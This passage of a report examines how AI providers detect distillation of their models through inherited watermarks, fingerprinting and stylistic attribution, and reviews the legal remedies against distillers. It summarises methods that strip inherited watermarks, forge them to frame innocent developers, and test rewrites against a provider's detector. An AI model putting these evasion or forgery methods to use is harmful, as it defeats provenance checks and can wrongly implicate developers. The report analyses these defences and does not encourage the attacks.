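A test with access to the weights still detected the mark after fine-tuning in 82% of the students trained further on general reasoning and 97% of those trained on multilingual mathematics. But it used the distiller's own training exchanges, which a provider would need to have kept. With a three-token mark, the new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training data carried the mark, and it caught more than 90% of students only when about 75% did. A laboratory that mixes a teacher's answers with plenty of other data and then continues training could go undetected without trying to evade the test.

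### Fingerprints designed to be learned

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapt antidistillation sampling so that the student learns a detectable pattern instead of becoming worse at a task. As before, a small proxy model stands in for the unknown student. If q is the proxy's probability for a token and L is the total probability of all green tokens, the method adjusts the token's score in proportion to

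q × (1 − L) if the token is green, and −q × L if it is not.

If L is 0.6, a green token with a probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.0004. The method therefore concentrates on words that the student is likely to use anyway, and so is likely to absorb.

At the same teacher accuracy on school mathematics, the fingerprint produced a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary green-list mark. A p-value of 0.01 is still modest evidence for a serious accusation. Stronger settings make the teacher less accurate, and in a test with partly marked training data it solved only 52% of the problems. Xu and colleagues expect providers to fingerprint only requests that already look like extraction, which would require the monitoring that this approach was supposed to avoid.

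A distiller can also remove a watermark deliberately. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports two methods that eliminated inherited watermarks. The first paraphrased the training text in a way that targeted the watermark. The second counteracted the watermark as the student generated text, and it preserved what the student had learned from the teacher.

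Watermarks can also be forged. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) warns that someone could imitate a model's watermark and attach it to damaging text. According to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, researchers at ETH Zurich forged watermarks with a success rate above 80%, for less than $50 in queries. A forger could put text with a fake watermark into a public dataset, and an innocent developer who trained on it might then look like a distiller.

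### Recognising a teacher without a mark

Most answers that distillers have collected so far carried no known watermark, so researchers also look for the teacher model's writing patterns in the student's output. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught You That?* that shared phrases alone were unreliable evidence. Grammatical patterns, such as frequent use of an article followed by two adjectives and a noun, were more informative. Their method identifies the likely teacher from a fixed list of candidates.

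Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, they calculate how much better the student predicts the teacher's text than the earlier version did:

score = ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(student)

Here ℓ is the average negative log probability per token, so a lower value means a better prediction. Suppose that between the earlier version of the student and the current one, ℓ falls from 1.20 to 0.90 on teacher A's text and from 0.70 to 0.65 on teacher B's. Both versions predict B's text better than A's, but the improvement is larger on A's text (0.30 versus 0.05), which suggests that A was the source.

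This method chose the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students the researchers trained, and 32 training examples were enough to leave a signal in one of them. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven published models. It failed for two of the three teachers in the controlled test when it used the student's predictions without the earlier version.

It is harder to tell whether any distillation took place. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold for the gap between the two best candidate teachers. It was correct in 83% of cases for students not used to calibrate it, but in only 61% when the teacher was new. When the teacher was new and was also removed from the list of candidates, the full test wrongly identified another model as the teacher for five of the 19 students.

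The method also requires the probabilities that the student assigns to a given text, which published weights provide but commercial APIs often do not. When the researchers compared only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, they never identified it correctly. An outside auditor would face this problem with Claude or GPT. The companies hold the full traces, but the output of a student that learned from summaries may not closely resemble them.

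*A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) calibrates its test by training two sets of comparison models, one distilled and one independent. The test caught every distilled suspect at a 2% significance level, but the study covered only one teacher and one kind of student.

A strong language model may be able to recognise a model's style without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct company for 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

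These mistakes fit the accusations of distillation, but a model that does not recognise an author may guess a famous one. Desai's group thinks this explains most of the open-weight texts wrongly attributed to Claude. Guessing is a weaker explanation for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, because the models making the attributions identified specific habits of Claude's in their texts, such as dry wit, and found them far less often in texts from earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift. This is fairly good evidence that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came to write like Claude, though it does not show how.

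### Borrowed names and AI text on the web

A model calling itself Claude is weak evidence that it was distilled from Claude, because models often misidentify themselves. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named another organisation as their developer. OpenAI was the most common false answer, followed by DeepSeek and Anthropic, and the 11 included models from the Allen Institute for AI and Mistral. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) mentions that Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as a Baidu model when asked in Chinese. This seems more likely to have come from Chinese web pages in Gemini's training data than from Google distilling Baidu's model.

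The absence of such confusion is also weak evidence that a model wasn't distilled. Microsoft built Phi-4 largely by distilling GPT, but *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found that it mostly named Microsoft, alone or with OpenAI, as its developer. A model's claims about its identity can also conflict with attribution based on its text. Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, yet Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of Kimi's texts in Desai's test to Moonshot.

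The main difficulty for all these tests is that AI-written text has spread across the web. A developer that collects public pages will also collect Claude's essays, its turns of phrase and conversations in which it gives its name. One model can also influence another indirectly, through a third. Rawat's method suggests that Alibaba's QwQ-32B learned from DeepSeek-R1, and it ranks OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ model near the top of the possible teachers for DeepSeek-R1 itself. The researchers call these results preliminary. If both links were real, QwQ could resemble o1 even if Alibaba never sent o1 a prompt.

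Watermarks reduce this problem but do not remove it. A positive test shows that a student model trained on marked text, but not who collected that text. If only one page in a thousand of the training data came from Claude, existing tests would probably find nothing, so a strong result points to a concentrated source. That source could still be a public dataset of Claude's reasoning or logs from a proxy reseller.

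### Claude's watermark and the AI Act

Claude's text now carries a watermark that Anthropic introduced to comply with the EU AI Act rather than to detect distillation. Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. United Nations University notes that the marking has to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", and that the accompanying Code of Practice exempts texts under 200 tokens.

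Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. Like TextSeal, the watermark changes only the source of the random choices between words. Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 have carried it from the start, and Anthropic has been adding it to older models. The company applies it worldwide, including on other companies' cloud platforms.

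A transparency mark of this kind can in principle reveal distillation. Chang's group also trained 50 student models on SynthID-marked text with a three-token window, and detected 96% of them at a 1% false positive rate and 78% at 0.1%. Neither of Anthropic's descriptions of its mark mentions distillation, and no published study has tested a suspected copy for Claude's mark.

The search would be harder than in the experiment for several reasons. Answers collected before August 2026 do not carry the mark, so the mark cannot settle the accusations Anthropic made in February and June. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the mark may be unreliable on six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, if the customer changes settings such as the temperature, which a distiller could do deliberately. Code carries less of the mark than prose, and coding was one of the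 main targets of the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns. Chang's student models also learned from full reasoning traces, which Claude does not show to customers.

CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that a developer has already released a tool to remove the mark. A distiller with access to Anthropic's detector could also check whether rewriting the text had removed it. The detector is in private preview for groups including regulators, journalists, researchers and certain businesses, and Anthropic plans to make it more widely available. This access serves the purpose of Article 50, but it makes the mark less dependable as evidence against a determined laboratory.

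Anthropic calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive", because Claude may only have edited or translated the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) makes the same point about proofreading. If a developer had Claude translate its manuals and then trained a model on the translations, the model could test positive even though the knowledge in the manuals came from the developer's own staff.

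A provider can tell everyone about a watermark, which is one advantage over the hidden marker in Claude Code. Only the key has to stay secret, so customers can know that the mark exists and roughly how it works without being able to read it.

### One mark for everyone, or one for each account

Anthropic uses the same kind of mark for everyone and says that neither the mark nor the key contains anything about the user, the organisation or the chat. The company can apply the mark without monitoring anyone, and testing a competitor's model later involves no customer data.

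Giving each account its own key could also let a provider identify who collected a student model's training data. But every e-mail, essay or anonymous complaint that a customer wrote with the provider's model would then carry a hidden mark identifying the account. Anyone who held the keys, or obtained them through a court order or a break-in, could trace the text to its author. The mark would be personal data for the provider, which would need a legal basis for tracking all its customers this way.

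Account marks would probably not catch large campaigns either. With 24,000 accounts, as in Anthropic's February disclosure, the average account would contribute about 0.004% of the collected text, far below the share that any of these tests needs. If a provider compared one suspect with the keys of a million accounts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would expect about 1,000 false matches. It would be more sensible to use a separate key for each month or each cloud platform, which could show when or by what route the text left the provider without tracking individual users.

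Comparing the styles of two models also does not expose users, but the same technique can identify people by their writing. In Desai's study, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 conference. A provider that applied this technique to stored prompts might be able to identify customers even after deleting their names and account numbers.

Testing the student model comes too late to prevent the copying. The competitor has usually released its model by then, and if it keeps the model for internal use, the provider may never get to test it. A positive result identifies the teacher model but rarely the account used to copy it, so the provider often still does not know which customer to ban. In court, the provider would also have to connect the marked text to somebody who had agreed to its terms.

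The test could be more useful as a check on account linking. If metadata suggests that a laboratory is collecting answers about coding, the provider can test that laboratory's next coding model. A positive result would support the attribution with evidence from outside the provider's logs, and an independent auditor with the key could repeat the test without seeing customers' prompts. A negative result would not clear the laboratory, because ordinary fine-tuning can hide the watermark.

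## Suing a distiller: Compulife v. Newman

A provider that could recover its losses in court, or have a judge stop the sale of a copied model, would have less reason to search everyone's prompts for copying in progress. No American provider is known to have sued over a large distillation campaign, so the closest guide is Compulife v. Newman, a dispute about life insurance quotes. An American appeals court held that competitors had misappropriated a trade secret by using a bot to collect quotes that anyone could look up one at a time.

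### Millions of insurance quotes

Compulife sells software that compares life insurance prices. The software uses an encrypted database of rates, some of which insurers supply before they publish them. Anyone could get quotes from the database through a public website, and Compulife did not limit how many.

David Rutstein, a former insurance agent permanently banned from the profession, ran websites that competed with Compulife. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2024), he obtained Compulife's software by falsely claiming in an email to work with one of its licensed customers. His associate Moses Newman then supervised a bot that repeatedly queried Compulife's public website. Midpage's *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Moses* puts the total at more than 43 million quotes for just two ZIP codes. The defendants used the quotes on their own sites, and Compulife's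 sales fell.

The first trial judge rejected the trade-secret claim because the quotes were public. In 2020 the appeals court disagreed and ordered new findings. Proskauer's *Wholesale Scraping of Public Data May Be Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2020) explains that looking up quotes by hand would generally have been allowed, but that automatically copying large parts of the database could be "improper means", which the law requires for misappropriation. Compulife won the second trial, and the court awarded it $184,225.87 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld the trade-secret judgment in August 2024.

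The Eleventh Circuit reasoned that a compilation can be secret even if each item in it is public, because nobody could have assembled the whole by hand. It also held that conduct can be improper without breaking any other law. For this it relied on a 1970 case in which photographers flew over an unfinished DuPont factory to discover a secret process. The court in that case held that DuPont did not have to put a roof over the site to keep its legal protection.

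Nobody established how much of the database the defendants took. The trial court's estimate ranged from 3 million to 43.5 million quotes. The appeals court accepted that they had taken enough to threaten Compulife's business, because the company's revenue and subscriptions had declined while its quotes kept appearing on the defendants' site.

Trade-secret law requires reasonable precautions, and Compulife kept its protection even though it had not capped the number of quotes or verified Rutstein's email. By the same reasoning, a provider should not have to read all its customers' prompts to keep its right to sue.

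### Are a model's answers like insurance quotes?

Distillation most resembles *Compulife* when a distiller uses false accounts to obtain, by deception, reasoning that the provider withholds from everyone. The resemblance is much weaker for ordinary answers, which the provider sells to anyone who pays.

Compulife's database existed before the bot queried it, and each quote revealed a piece of it. A model generates most answers on request, so there is no fixed collection to steal. The provider would have to argue that millions of answers together disclose a secret about how the model behaves, and define that secret precisely enough for a court to protect it.

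Automation is also less suspicious on an API, because APIs are built for it. The Eleventh Circuit acknowledged that scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, "may be perfectly legitimate", and emphasised that the defendants had deceived Compulife. A laboratory that bought answers under its own name could argue that its case differs on both points. The ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California.

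A distiller would probably also call its work reverse engineering, or studying a product to learn how it works. The American trade-secret statute expressly excludes reverse engineering from the improper means of acquiring a secret. The EU Trade Secrets Directive permits people to observe, study, take apart or test a publicly available product, unless they are under a legally valid duty not to acquire the secret. A contract can create such a duty, though the directive's recitals allow national law to limit such contract terms. Compulife's website had no user agreement when the bot ran, as Proskauer's *Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2024) notes, so the courts did not have to decide how a contractual ban would have affected the case.

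Compulife could be more useful against a laboratory that buys conversations from a proxy reseller. Under the Florida law in the case, a person misappropriates a secret by using it if they had reason to know that someone else had obtained it improperly. All four defendants were jointly liable for the full damages, including Rutstein's son, who had mainly lent his name and insurance licence. A reseller that knowingly worked with a distiller could face the same liability, but a student who bought cheap access from the reseller would not.

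### Terms that forbid training a competitor

Breach of contract is the most direct claim, because the provider does not have to show that anything was secret. Courts have enforced terms comparable to the providers' bans on training competitors. LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under computer-access law, but in 2022 a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

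A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a laboratory buys logs from a reseller, the reseller has broken the terms, but the laboratory may never have accepted them. Damages are uncertain too. The distiller usually paid the listed price for each answer, so the provider has to prove that it lost sales to the student model.

American copyright law can also override a contract claim that amounts to a ban on copying. The website Genius suspected Google of displaying song lyrics copied from its pages, so it hid a message in the pattern of straight and curly apostrophes, and the pattern appeared in Google's search results. Genius still lost in 2022 because a federal appeals court held that its contract claim was really a copyright claim, and Genius did not own the lyrics. An AI provider could argue that its terms restrict training, which is more than copying, but its position is similar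 to Genius's if it owns no rights in the answers.

### Copyright and Thomson Reuters v. Ross

American copyright requires a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in 2025, so providers have few rights to enforce in their models' answers. They also assign any rights they do have to the customer. Anthropic's terms make that assignment depend on the customer's compliance, but this lets Anthropic keep rights only if they exist in the first place.

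Compulife's copyright claim over its website code shows how much a court may disregard. The defendants had copied 84% of the code. After the trial judge excluded obvious labels and standard techniques, the copied material that was protected came to 27 of 347 lines, or about 8%. The Eleventh Circuit sent the claim back because the judge had not considered whether the arrangement of the code was original. A court that applied the same filter to a model's answers might have nothing left to compare.

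Thomson Reuters v. Ross is the leading American appeal ruling on training a rival product with someone else's text. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build an AI search engine for lawyers. Thomson Reuters refused to license the content of Westlaw, its legal database, to Ross, according to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. Ross then trained its system on about 25,000 memos derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law in court decisions.

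*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Third Circuit, 29 September 2026) held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. It also rejected Ross's defence of fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses, because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Ross asked the full court to reconsider, saying the judges had "asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December, and Ross plans to go to the Supreme Court (Faisal, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, 2026).

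The ruling is of limited use to AI providers because it concerned headnotes that human editors wrote and Thomson Reuters owned. The court also stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* predicts that lawyers will test its reasoning in cases that do. Authors and publishers may gain more from the ruling, because they can cite it against providers that train on their work.

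### Computer access and false accounts

Compulife also sued under a Florida anti-hacking law, but that claim failed in 2020. *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring* (McCarthy, 2020) contrasts the trade-secret ruling with two other appeals court decisions from the period that made it harder to use the federal computer-crime statute against scraping. A distiller with a valid account is in a fairly strong position against anti-hacking claims because the provider gave it access.

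A claim of unauthorised access is stronger once the provider has banned the distiller. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a federal appeals court found a company's access unauthorised because it had continued after Facebook formally demanded that it stop. A provider that identifies a laboratory could send it a similar demand, which would strengthen a later case without further monitoring. Access with a stolen API key should be unauthorised from the start.

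A fraud claim would concern the lies told to open accounts, such as a false name or country. The provider would have to show that it relied on the lie and suffered harm. Prosecutors would have an easier task in one respect, because the Supreme Court held in Kousisis v. United States (2025) that obtaining money or property through a material lie can be federal fraud even if the defendant did not intend to cause a financial loss. Paying the full price for access would therefore not necessarily be a defence, but prosecutors would still have to show that the answers or the access counted as property.

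### Objections to the providers' claims

A provider can legally give customers the rights in an answer and still forbid them to train on it, though critics find this odd, because an owner can promise not to use property in a certain way. But giving away the rights weakens the provider's claim against anyone who made no such promise, including a developer who finds the answers in a public dataset.

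The charge of hypocrisy matters less in court than in public debate. American judges can refuse certain remedies to a claimant with "unclean hands", but usually only if the misconduct is closely related to the claim, so Anthropic's use of pirated books would probably not excuse a laboratory that opened false accounts. Providers also answer that training on public text is lawful. A federal judge ruled in 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that its collection of pirated copies was not. Providers can add that a customer who distils has broken a promise, whereas the writers of those books had no contract with Anthropic. That argument is weaker against websites whose terms prohibited scraping, and Reddit alleges that Anthropic scraped its site in breach of such terms.

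The effect on competition seems a more serious objection. If every leading provider forbids training on its outputs, a new company cannot use the best tools to develop an alternative, and a university that publishes a model may be unsure whether it counts as a competitor. California generally prohibits contracts that keep someone out of a lawful business, but since Ixchel v. Biogen (2020) its courts have asked whether a restriction between businesses is reasonable. Ross made a related argument in its defence, that Thomson Reuters was misusing its copyright to suppress competition, but the trial judge rejected it in 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

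Providers reply that competitors remain free to build models from other data, and that nobody would pay for expensive research if rivals could immediately copy the results. These are good arguments for banning systematic extraction. They are much weaker arguments for banning the use of Claude to write part of a competitor's code or the publication of a small research model, because neither copies much of what the provider invested in.

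### Bills and sanctions

Congress has considered government action against distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would create a public list of companies that extract American models. According to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), the bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee without opposition. It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

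Critics raise two objections to the bill. It relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, so a provider could expand the grounds for federal sanctions by rewriting a private contract. It also sets a low standard of evidence, which could put a company on the list on a provider's word. Critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also propose a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, and protection for open-source development and safety research. These changes would bring the bill closer to the facts of Compulife, where the court had evidence of both deception and bulk copying.

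A milder bipartisan bill, announced in October, would have NIST develop guidance on distillation and bring companies together to discuss defences (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In November, a joint report by two Republican committee chairmen, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), recommended that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction". Neither the bill nor the recommendation has become law.

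The government could act without a new statute. A law enacted in January 2023 requires sanctions against foreigners who commit significant thefts of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy. To use it, officials would have to treat a model's answers or hidden reasoning as trade secrets, and Compulife leaves open whether they are. Hansen instead favours the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025 for supporting China's military modernisation. No sanction is known to have been imposed specifically for distillation.

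### What a judgment is worth

Compulife sued in 2016 and did not secure its trade-secret judgment until 2024. A copied model would be obsolete long before a case of that length ended, though a judge can issue an injunction earlier ordering the defendant to stop. An injunction cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

American law can apply to a Chinese company if part of the misappropriation takes place in the United States. In Motorola v. Hytera (2024), an appeals court allowed trade-secret damages for a Chinese manufacturer's worldwide sales because it had promoted the products at American trade shows. But the money is hard to collect if the company has no assets outside China, since Chinese courts are unlikely to enforce such a judgment. Legal action is therefore a realistic substitute for some monitoring of American and European competitors,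 whose customers and bank accounts are within a court's reach, but a much weaker deterrent to a laboratory that operates only in China.

### Evidence without everyone's logs

Most of what a provider needs to prove concerns the suspected accounts, the defendant or the provider's own business.

| What the provider must prove | Useful evidence | Whose data it uses |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant accepted the terms | The version accepted, with the date and account details | The suspected accounts |
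| The defendant controlled the accounts | Payment records, IP addresses, links to employees | The suspected accounts |
| The defendant took answers in bulk or by deception | Prompts and answers, false registration details, bans evaded | The suspected accounts |
| The answers trained a competing model | Watermark tests, the defendant's training files and emails | The defendant |
| The provider lost money | Sales, prices and cancelled contracts | The provider |

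Once a case begins, the provider can demand the defendant's training records, which are better evidence of what happened to the answers than the provider's logs. A Chinese company may refuse, because China's Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. An American judge can penalise the refusal or let the jury draw conclusions from it.

The duty to preserve evidence normally begins when a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and it covers only relevant material, so a provider can preserve data from only the suspected accounts. The provider should record why it selected each account and which version of the detector it used. It can also hash each saved file and deposit the hashes with an outside party, who can later confirm, without seeing the files, that nobody has altered them.

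Proxy resellers' accounts need more care because they also contain bystanders' prompts. The provider could save the repeated templates and account records first, then encrypt the remaining text under a key held by an outside lawyer or a court-appointed expert. The provider should delete the file if it drops the claim or the time limit for suing passes. Under the federal trade-secret statute, that limit is three years from when the owner discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it.

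A defendant accused through statistical detection will want to know how often the method flags innocent customers. The provider can prepare by keeping dated records of the detector's error rates and having an independent expert test it on a small random sample of conversations before their text is due for deletion. Otherwise the defendant may demand a much larger sample. In the copyright litigation over ChatGPT, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, almost all of them from people with no part in the dispute.
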